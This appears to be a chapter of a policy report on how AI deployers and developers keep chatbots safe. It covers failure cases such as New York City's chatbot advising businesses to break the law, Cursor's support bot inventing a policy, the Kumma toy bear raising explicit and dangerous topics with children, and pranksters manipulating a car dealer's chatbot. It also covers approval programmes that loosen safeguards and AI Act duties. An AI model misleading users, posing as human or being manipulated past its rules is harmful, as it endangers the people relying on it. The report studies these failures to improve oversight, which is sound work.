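None of the main accounts describes what testing these deployers did before launch, so we can't say they did none. But the faults were easy to find. New York's chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage. A city lawyer could have written 50 questions about rules like this in a morning and checked the answers in an afternoon. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the software "unproven without oversight" in NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

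Testers would have needed to ask each question more than once. A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent when a landlord doesn't make repairs, and got an unqualified no. Reporters then repeated his question word for word, twice, and both responses were very different from his, perhaps because the city was changing the software at the time. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer three times in ten, a tester who asks once will miss the fault 70 per cent of the time, while one who asks ten times will miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), assuming the answers are independent.

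At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup published its investigation the same month.

DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before. The company had used AI in its chatbot for years, but a long record with one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave. A deployer needs a set of test questions to rerun after every update, including those made by its supplier.

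The toy makers needed to test their products in longer conversations. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four talking toys for *Toyland Report 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers market such toys for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The group reports that the toys' safeguards varied in effectiveness and could at times "break down entirely" (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Some conversations with Kumma, FoloToy's bear, lasted up to an hour, so someone at FoloToy who asked it only ten questions could have missed the problem.

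CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that the researchers admitted a child is unlikely to bring up sexual fetishes with a teddy bear or to ask the follow-up questions an adult would. They were more surprised that Kumma kept introducing explicit ideas of its own. A safety argument should weigh the two findings differently, because the sexual conversations depended partly on adult testers, whereas a five-year-old might well ask where the matches are.

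Companies often fixed these problems quickly. About a day after White's screenshots spread, The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that FoloToy withdrew Kumma for a safety audit and had it back on sale within about a month, and that the consumer group found it no longer explained how to light matches. A deployer that can add a safeguard this quickly after a scandal could probably have added it before launch.

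New York was slower to act. Eric Adams, then the mayor, kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports. By 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first exposé, the city had taken it down.

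### Outsiders found the faults first

In every case, a customer, website visitor, journalist or campaigner exposed the fault. Fullpath came closest to catching the fault itself, because its software automatically flagged unusual traffic on the dealer's site, but White's screenshots were already spreading by then. The dealership, whose name was on the chatbot, knew even less. It didn't build the chatbot, monitor it or switch it off. When Business Insider phoned, a salesperson had heard of some strange activity on the website but couldn't say much about it.

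There is little sign that the model suppliers noticed anything either. OpenAI monitors its customers' use, yet it suspended FoloToy only after the consumer group had published its report. Perhaps OpenAI's monitoring missed Kumma's conversations, or flagged them and nobody acted. Or perhaps few real children had such conversations, and there was little to find. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, but a developer that wants credit for its monitoring should be able to.

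The suspension also did not settle who was using OpenAI's models. Futurism reports that FoloToy was still advertising access to GPT-5.1 when the group followed up in 2026, while OpenAI maintained that it had cut the company off. FoloToy may have been making a false claim, using a new account or running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. According to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with a second toy maker, Alilo, and had seen no traffic from its web domain. Both could be true even if Alilo was using OpenAI's models through an intermediary.

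### What better training could have prevented

Training a model to put the deployer's instructions above the end user's would have helped most with the $1 car and the swearing, if the deployers had written suitable instructions, as DPD seems to have done. These two failures also harmed customers the least.

Training could have prevented some of the chatbot errors in New York and at Cursor. A model trained to admit ignorance might have truthfully told Cursor's customers that it didn't know why they were being logged out, and they would have looked for someone who did. But it couldn't have known Cursor's login policy unless Anysphere supplied it. In New York, only the city could keep the source pages correct and decide which legal questions to send to a person.

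The teddy bear case is less clear-cut. A question about where to find matches is harmless from an adult, and a model can't see who is holding the toy. But a toy's standing instructions would usually make clear that it is a toy, and a developer could train its model to treat that as a sign that a child is listening. Still, only FoloToy was in a position to test the finished bear for an hour at a time.

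If Air Canada's chatbot was a script, training could not have helped. Training also could not have fixed DPD's missing phone number or Sam's missing label, because both depended entirely on the deployers.

### What these cases can't show

All six cases are known because somebody made them public, so they show how safeguards fail but not how often. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used its chatbots. One of them became famous, but the others may have had the same weakness without anyone trying to exploit it. Horwitz also pointed out that the pranksters had failed far more often than they succeeded, and Business Insider saw logs in which the chatbot turned down silly requests. His point about the model is fair, but anyone can copy a successful prompt once it is public.

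Drawing cases from news stories also affects the patterns. Newspapers don't report faults that deployers find and fix before launch, so the stories will nearly always show outsiders finding the fault first. To learn whether testing or a staffed phone line prevents failures, researchers would have to compare these chatbots with similar ones that had those safeguards, including any that failed anyway. As with the database of invented court citations, nobody has counted the cases that went well.

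News coverage probably favours failures that are funny or shocking and fit in a screenshot. A patient whose clinic's chatbot gives her a plausible but wrong dose has no striking screenshot to post, and may never connect the reply with feeling ill a week later. A waiter whose employer kept his tips on a chatbot's advice wouldn't have seen the conversation.

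## Approving uses and limiting access before deployment

A developer can ask about a deployer's safeguards before granting access, rather than waiting for customers to report failures. If OpenAI had required FoloToy to demonstrate its talking bear before approving it, a reviewer who talked to it for an hour might have found what the consumer group found.

### Checks a developer can make

Suppose the clinic wants to use a model for medication advice, and the developer requires approval. The clinic's manager writes on the application form that a nurse will read every reply, but a careless manager could easily write the same thing. An identity check then confirms that the clinic exists and that the manager works there. This keeps out impostors but doesn't show whether a nurse will read the replies.

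The developer learns more if one of its staff reviews the proposed use and asks questions, such as who reads the replies when the nurse is on holiday. If the manager has no answer, the developer has found a gap before it could hurt a patient. Written conditions record what the clinic promised, so the developer has clear grounds for withdrawing access if the clinic breaks those promises.

At this stage the developer has only heard the clinic's plans. A trial period, perhaps limited to the clinic's first 100 patients, produces records of what the clinic actually does, which are useful only if someone reads them before lifting the limit. If approval has to be renewed, the clinic must answer the same questions again after the nurse has left or the software has changed.

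The developer can also try the product. A reviewer could pose as a patient, ask the clinic's chatbot whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets, and see whether the reply appears at once. This test takes ten minutes and would reveal a missing review queue, but it would not catch a nurse who approves replies without reading them.

### OpenAI's review of every product

OpenAI used to approve its customers' products one at a time. In the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI records adding "detailed case-by-case requirements" on 12 March 2021. According to Packt's *Going Live with OpenAI-Powered Apps*, a chapter in a handbook on building with GPT-3, every app needed OpenAI's approval before it went live. The approval process was meant to prevent intentional or accidental misuse and to help OpenAI plan its computing capacity.

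The rules covered both what a product was for and how it worked. A reply in the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* quotes a guideline against apps that misled end users into believing a human had written the responses. A reviewer could therefore have blocked a support bot like Cursor's "Sam" until its maker labeled it as AI.

OpenAI relaxed the process in stages. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list for its API, crediting progress with safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). It reorganised its guidelines as "App Review" on 9 March 2022, and from 25 October 2022 customers who complied with its policies could launch their product as soon as they submitted it.

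OpenAI's registration form from that period asked applicants for only a description of about two sentences, a screen recording of less than two minutes, and a confirmation that the product complied with the policy. The recording was meant to cover "any safety features or processes you want to draw our attention to", so an applicant with no safeguards could leave that part out. A customer in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* called the new system "a sort of self-assessment" and expected app owners to bear the loss if they had broken a rule.

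The applicant also had to confirm that the product sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that customers "can" include a similar identifier.

On 9 November 2022, 15 days after the previous change, OpenAI stopped requiring applications to be registered and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction", according to the announcement quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Pre-launch review may have continued in practice after the written rules changed, because a news report from March 2023, *The company also launched a more powerful API* (2023), describes OpenAI as still planning to replace that review with a mostly automated system.

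OpenAI was probably right about some kinds of misuse. A customer who intends to send spam won't put that on a form, but the spam will appear in the traffic. Monitoring also continues after launch and covers every customer. However, it can't show OpenAI whether a nurse reads the replies or the website has a phone number, which a reviewer could at least have asked about.

Judging what OpenAI gave up requires knowing how often its reviewers made applicants add a safeguard. The approval rate doesn't show this. If a reviewer sends a plan back because it has no way to reach a person, then approves the revised plan a week later, it still counts as an approval. Some applicants may also have added safeguards because they knew a review was coming.

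### Approval only for exceptions

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, made a similar change later. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, in November 2024 customers could use those models only for purposes they had selected on a registration form, and had to submit any new purpose separately. By June 2026 Microsoft no longer required a form for most models. Customers now need approval to use a few restricted models, or to turn off Microsoft's content filters or abuse monitoring.

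A supplier learns little about safeguards from a registered purpose. If the registration rule already applied when New York City launched its chatbot on Microsoft's service, the city could truthfully have selected a purpose such as answering questions from official documents, and nobody reading the form would have learned that the chatbot gave illegal advice.

Microsoft still reviews customers for some services, including face recognition, under a scheme it calls Limited Access. It accepts only customers who already work with one of its account teams, and rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. Applicants choose their use from a fixed list and hear back in 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer. For face recognition, Microsoft also bars use by or for US police departments and may periodically ask customers to verify their details again. On its cloud for US government bodies, customers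 must register every use of OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud*.

In 2021, OpenAI wanted to know what customers would build with its ordinary product. Developers now mostly ask for an explanation when a customer wants the developer's own safeguards loosened. A clinic needs Microsoft's approval to switch off a filter, but not to run a chatbot without a nurse. Anthropic's rule on human review has no approval step either. A safety argument can therefore use these programmes as evidence about security testers, but not about clinics.

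### Anthropic's programme for security work

Anthropic's Claude models block some cybersecurity work by default, because the same help could serve an attacker or a defender. The Cyber Verification Program lifts some of these blocks for approved customers. When the program began in April 2026, applicants filled in Anthropic's short *Cyber Use Case* form. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, has a researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon.

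One successful applicant posted Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed the submission and adjusted its safeguards to allow the uses the applicant had described. The approval covered one account, which Anthropic would continue to monitor. Anthropic could narrow or revoke the approval and would still block work such as ransomware development.

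On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this single level of access with three tiers (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Defense Access is for those protecting systems, including individuals. Red Team Access is for organizations that test security by attacking systems with permission, and Specialized Access is for those that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

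The table compares what four kinds of applicant have had to show.

| Application | What the applicant supplies | What the developer can verify | What the applicant only declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's app registration, October 2022 | Two sentences and a short recording | The features in the recording | That the product complies with the policy |
| Microsoft's Limited Access | A use from a fixed list, and an organization's email address | Who the customer is | What the customer will do |
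| Anthropic's Defense Access | Proof of identity, or business registration details, and a description of the work | Identity, and on some accounts how soon access keys expire | Stronger sign-in checks for staff |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | The same, plus evidence of professional testing | Public credentials, and on some accounts the number of users | Background checks on staff and control of their devices |

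A small testing firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with security certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or report. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

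The evidence covers who the applicants are, but Anthropic asks organizations to "attest" that they have the controls required to protect their access. Software enforces a few of these controls, but it cannot verify that a firm ran background checks on its staff. On Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access stays off unless the customer's access keys expire within seven days, and the two higher tiers stay off until the customer disables such keys. If a Red Team customer goes over 75 users, all its workspaces lose the higher access until the number comes down.

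### When the approved firm serves customers

Approval under the cyber programme initially covers only a firm's internal work. To use the higher access for its own customers, the firm has to apply again for each service or product. With this requirement, Anthropic comes close to approving a deployer-side safeguard in advance.

In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the deploying firm's staff operate the model and review its work, and customers receive only the finished result, not the model's raw output. A clinic would work this way if a nurse read every reply before it reached a patient. In a second category, for defensive products, customers can use what the firm has built but can't direct the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, so a firm can't get approval for an open chat window by promising to supervise it.

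A firm seeking approval describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week and does not list a demonstration or inspection among the requirements. The officer's signature gives the firm a reason to be truthful, but Anthropic still relies on the firm's word that its staff review the work. A firm that serves customers without this approval can be removed from the programme.

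Anthropic could use the same mechanism for medical advice, blocking advice on stopping or changing a medicine by default and lifting the block for a clinic that named its reviewer and demonstrated its review queue. The chatbot of a clinic that never applied would decline to give such advice, so Anthropic would not be relying on that clinic to have a reviewer.

### Biology

Anthropic also restricts the use of its models for biology. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development", because it passed requests about subjects such as virology to another model. The following month, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program run in partnership with the US government. They use Mythos 5.1, which is the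 same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for approved professionals.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a comparable scheme for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified cybersecurity defenders on 30 April 2026.

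Checking users may suit biology better than filtering text. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters fail for protein-design tools because nobody can reliably predict a new protein's function. It proposes three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, starting with research institutions that vouch for their users. A university can confirm that someone runs a laboratory far more easily than an AI company can. But the developer would then depend on the university's checks, and would need evidence that the university stops vouching for researchers when they leave.

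### OpenAI's approved exceptions

OpenAI's policy for November 2026 lets it grant specific partners exceptions to some of its prohibitions. OpenAI reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards that apply and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and the approval holds only for that partner, use and set of conditions. These are sensible things to review, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether its staff inspect the safeguards or read a description of them.

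OpenAI's October 2025 policy already required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the new version adds law enforcement. It also requires approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A business that only builds a model into its own product is exempt, so the clinic doesn't have to apply.

In its principles for national security work, OpenAI calls a partner's eligibility "only a threshold for engagement". It says that human judgment over critical decisions "must be meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack time to assess its output. It also wants officials to have the authority and access they need to oversee high-risk uses. This is a better standard for human review than either company sets for a clinic. But OpenAI accepts that it may have limited visibility into very sensitive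 settings, so somebody else has to confirm that partners meet the standard.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows how hard it can be to write such a condition. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI criticises other developers for having "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. Its own contract, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it might be able to weaken the condition without breaching the contract. However, the contract also cites a directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which may prevent part of the standard from changing.

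### What an approval proves

At best, an approval shows that the developer believed at the time that the applicant was who it claimed to be and had an acceptable plan. An approved firm may present its approval to its own customers as a judgement on how it operates. Anthropic's September approval email doesn't support that claim, because Anthropic based its decision on the firm's submission.

Plans also go out of date. Suppose a developer approves 100 clinics, each with a nurse who reads the replies, and each month 2 per cent of the clinics still doing this stop. After a year, about 78 clinics still have a nurse reading the replies (0.98¹²), and the average over the year is about 89. If the developer checked every three months and got the lapsed clinics to start again, the average would be about 97. The pressure sensor has the same problem when its owner tests it too rarely. Microsoft reserves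 the right to ask for details again, and Anthropic can review access at any time, but neither publishes a fixed renewal date.

Reviewers also misjudge applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for access to a cybersecurity model and five are attackers. If reviewers refuse four of the attackers and one in ten honest applicants, they turn away about 100 honest people and let one attacker in. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. An attacker with an independent one-in-five chance of approval each time would have about a 67 per cent chance of getting in within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). Checking earlier refusals would lower that figure, and allowing retries helps honest applicants who sent the wrong document.

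Loosening safeguards for an approved account also makes it more useful to a thief. Anthropic addresses this by limiting keys and users, and from 15 December 2026 its console will refuse access keys even for Defense Access. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. A safety argument should consider approval and these controls together, because approved applicants are safer customers only while they control their accounts.

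### Delay and exclusion

Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand is slowing the longer reviews. Specialized Access has no target. A two-week wait matters little to a clinic planning a chatbot for next year, but a company under attack can't wait even two days for help analysing the malware. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier receive it while they wait, which makes the delay less harmful.

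Some people can't apply for access at all. Microsoft offers Limited Access only to certain customers and isn't taking requests to become one. Anthropic offers its two higher cyber tiers only to organizations, which excludes independent researchers regardless of skill. A customer doing defensive work was told in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the programme is available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it, and a vaccine researcher elsewhere had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on expanding access.

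These rules favour applicants that already have certificates, a company domain and an account manager. A small hospital's security officer may have none of these. All three are easy to check and may well indicate better security, but they are weaker evidence that someone will use the model responsibly.

### Few customers and high stakes

Human review is practical only when there are few applicants. If each application takes three hours, a developer could review 50 biology laboratories every year in 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time. Reviewing 20,000 deployers would take 60,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time staff, and reviewers would probably only glance at each form.

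High stakes also justify the burden on honest applicants. Delaying 100 security testers is hard to justify if it only prevents a few spam emails, but reasonable if it keeps an attacker from getting a tool that can disable a power grid. The case for approval before deployment is stronger if the developer blocks the dangerous capability for everyone and reviews each exception itself, because someone seeking a weapon then can't get around the check by trying one deployer after another. They can still try a rival developer, download an open-weight model or steal an approved account.

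A developer could review the software firms that supply ordinary deployers. Fullpath's chatbots served several hundred car dealers, so one review could have caught a weakness they all shared. Similarly, a firm that sells chatbots to 50 clinics could show once that its software holds medication advice until someone approves it. The developer would still have to ask each clinic who approves the advice.

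## What legal duties on deployers add

If a clinic takes its nurse off the review queue, it breaks its contract with the developer, and only the developer can act on that breach. If a law also requires the nurse, a public authority can fine the clinic. A developer might argue that it can count on the nurse because the law requires one.

For a law to support the safety argument, it must cover the clinic, already be in force, and require the safeguard the argument relies on. In 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's chatbot laws meet all three conditions for the clinic's nurse.

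### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act uses "deployer" only for an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. If a software firm builds the clinic's chatbot on somebody else's model and sells it under the firm's own name, the firm is the "provider" of an AI system, the model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the clinic is the deployer. A clinic that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name is probably both provider and deployer. The Brussels think tank CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles in the Act.

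The strictest duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it | 2 August 2025 |
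| 25 | Original suppliers, when another firm turns their system into a high-risk one | Share documentation, known faults and access for testing | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | Firms that build chatbots, among others | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |

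Article 53 requires a developer to include its usage policy in the information it supplies. The developer must therefore pass on its rules about human review, but this doesn't make those rules law. The developer must give the information to the firm that builds the chatbot, so a clinic that only uses the chatbot may never see it. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model is among the most advanced.

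Article 26 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the nurse. Deployers must assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to the copy of *Article 26* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website. This duty resembles Anthropic's rule on qualified reviewers and has similar gaps. An inspector could argue that a nurse with 18 seconds per reply lacks support, but the article sets no minimum time and doesn't require anyone to test her with planted errors. It also lets deployers decide how to organise their staff.

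Deployers must report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities. If a software firm built the clinic's chatbot, the clinic reports to that firm, and the model's developer may not learn of the incident unless the firm passes the report on.

### When the high-risk duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties in July 2026. It explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, a developer can't argue that Article 26 already requires deployers to have reviewers.

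An employer's hiring screen falls under the earlier date. Medication advice isn't on the list of sensitive uses, but software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device. A clinic whose chatbot counts as one would probably have until August 2028 to comply. The clinic would have no high-risk duties for a chatbot that only books appointments.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to new copies of the same design, so an employer could buy a copy of an older hiring tool in 2029 and still have no duty under Article 26 to assign a reviewer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending law doesn't make clear whether replacing the model inside an old tool counts as a significant change.

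The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A developer therefore can't infer from the law that the nurse knows how the chatbot tends to fail.

### When a developer forbids a use

Suppose a company supplies a general-purpose chatbot, and a software firm adapts it to screen job applicants. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier must give the firm technical documentation, warn it about known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system. But the supplier has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

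A supplier can reduce its duties by forbidding the use of its system for hiring, and any firm that ignores the ban will have less information about the system's faults. The ban limits the scope of the safety argument, but it doesn't show that nobody uses the system for hiring.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make a token ban on high-risk uses less useful. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A document can contain evidence both for and against an exclusion, as OpenAI's gpt-oss model card does on health, although that card describes models and the draft guidelines concern complete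 systems.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. The Omnibus added suppliers of AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. A developer could use the agreement to state its conditions of use and request records in return. The law only requires the supplier to give information and help to the firm building the system, so the developer would have to negotiate for evidence about reviewers.

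For one kind of harm, European Union lawmakers made the provider responsible for foreseeable misuse. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not supply a system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU lists usage restrictions, refusal training and filters as possible safeguards. The measures must demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm, and a clause in a usage policy would be weak evidence that they do.

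### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to the duties of general-purpose model developers. Independent experts drafted it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which could cause harm large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

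In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the principle that a developer assessing large-scale risks should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the design of the whole system and any "other software into which the model may be integrated". The developer should also consider the computing power the model will have when it runs. One reason they give is that these factors can change how well safeguards work.

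A developer that follows this principle has to assess more than the model on its own. If customers are likely to connect the model to software that orders laboratory supplies, the assessment should cover what the model could do with that software. By the same reasoning, the developer should expect some customers to leave out a recommended filter. The drafters don't say this explicitly, but a developer that considered only careful customers would ignore much of what is foreseeable.

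The principle appears in the chapter's introductory recitals, which guide how signatories read the commitments. It also concerns large-scale risks, so wrong advice about blood pressure tablets would rarely qualify. Every signatory must assess four such risks: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outsiders may also find it hard to check how a developer applied the principle, because CSET notes that signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only in limited circumstances.

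Sources disagree about the legal benefit of signing. CSET and Gardhouse and colleagues both describe a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a signatory who follows the Code complies with the Act. But the European Union's 2026 regulation states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Developers can still use the Code to help demonstrate compliance, but a reviewer shouldn't treat a signature as proof that they comply.

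### Laws that require a notice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required firms that design chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A clinic that buys a chatbot should therefore find the notice already built in. *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that open-source chatbots are not exempt.

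California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

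SB 243 requires more than notices. An operator must have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A developer whose model runs in companion apps could use the published protocols to test whether each app follows its own. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, and a homework app would be covered only if it also acted as a companion.

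California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies more directly to the clinic. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The clinic can therefore comply without a nurse by displaying the disclaimer and a phone number, so AB 3030 doesn't support a developer's safety argument that assumes a nurse reads every reply. Making the notice compulsory also doesn't make it better at stopping patients from following wrong advice.

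### When makers may rely on someone else's warning

Manufacturers have long argued in American courts that someone else should have warned the injured person. Two doctrines set out when that defence works.

Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a company that makes a prescription drug can usually fulfil its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The patient can't get the drug without a prescription, and the doctor can weigh its risks for that particular patient. The doctrine doesn't protect a company that gives the doctor a poor warning.

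Courts have refused the defence when no doctor makes that judgement. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a baby caught polio after a nurse gave her an oral vaccine at a public clinic in Texas. The maker had put a warning in the package, but no doctor had considered the baby's case and nobody had warned her mother. A federal appeals court held the maker responsible because the company had reason to know that people would receive its vaccine this way. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court also refused to let makers that advertise a drug directly to patients rely entirely on doctors to warn them.

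A pharmacy won't dispense a prescription drug until a doctor has approved it. The clinic's chatbot will send advice whether or not a nurse has reviewed it, unless somebody builds a similar barrier. The developer's position would be closer to the drug maker's if the developer blocked medication advice until the clinic named a reviewer and set up a queue for review.

The *bulk supplier* and *sophisticated purchaser* doctrines protect companies that sell materials such as chemicals to other businesses. A company that delivers solvent by tanker can't show a warning label to every factory worker, so it may be able to rely on the factory's owner to warn them. The owner must know about the danger, either from the supplier's warning or because it already understood the material, and it must be reasonable for the supplier to rely on the owner.

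In *Adams v. Union Carbide* (1984), a federal appeals court accepted this defence after a General Motors worker became ill from a chemical. Union Carbide had warned General Motors about the chemical, and General Motors had kept its information up to date. The court found Union Carbide's reliance on General Motors reasonable partly because General Motors had its own legal duty to provide a safe workplace. This is the nearest precedent for a developer that wants to cite its customers' legal duties, but the court also had evidence that the two companies had exchanged safety information.

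The California Supreme Court was stricter in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about asbestos sold to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer with long experience of the material. The court held that a supplier must show it "actually and reasonably relied" on the buyer to warn others. The buyer's expertise wasn't enough, and the court let the jury's verdict against the supplier stand. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could practically warn people itself.

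A developer that accepts thousands of customers through an online form would struggle to show that it actually relied on any one clinic. It could make a better case that it relied on a hospital group whose safety staff it had met and whose records it had seen. If the developer hosts the model, it may also be able to put some warnings in the replies, which weakens the claim that only the clinic could reach the patient.

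These cases decide who pays for an injury, and they mostly concern warnings. Courts haven't settled how far the doctrines apply to AI models. A developer could win under either doctrine even if every patient received bad advice, so a successful defence wouldn't show that its model was safe.

### What a legal duty changes

A developer loses revenue when it cuts off a deployer, so a legal duty helps by adding an enforcer, such as a regulator, that doesn't depend on the deployer's business. Courts can also act as enforcers, as when a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer.

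In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most deployers. A national authority might fine a deployer, such as a clinic, without the model's developer finding out.

A legal duty changes little if nobody checks compliance, and the threat of a fine can be weak for a small organization. For small firms, the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a practice with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €30,000. If the authority inspected one practice in 100 each year and always imposed the maximum, a practice that skipped review would pay an average of €300 a year in fines. Having a nurse spend 20 hours a year on the review queue at €30 an hour would cost €600. Few managers would make this calculation,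 and a patient's complaint could bring an inspector sooner.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. If the clinic's software logs each approval, an inspector could find replies that a nurse approved within four seconds. The developer has no general right to see a clinic's logs, so it would need contractual access or published findings from an authority.

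A developer cannot tell from a legal duty alone how many deployers comply with it. Suppose only half of clinics had a nurse reading the model's replies before the law required it. Untested nurses might stop 20 of every 100 dangerous answers they read, so 90 of the model's 100 dangerous answers would reach patients. If inspectors later visited a random sample of clinics and found nurses reading replies in 85 per cent of them, the developer could use that figure to estimate that 83 would reach patients. With full compliance, 80 would. Without the inspections, the developer would not know whether the number was still 90 after the law changed.

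## Measuring whether deployers apply the safeguards

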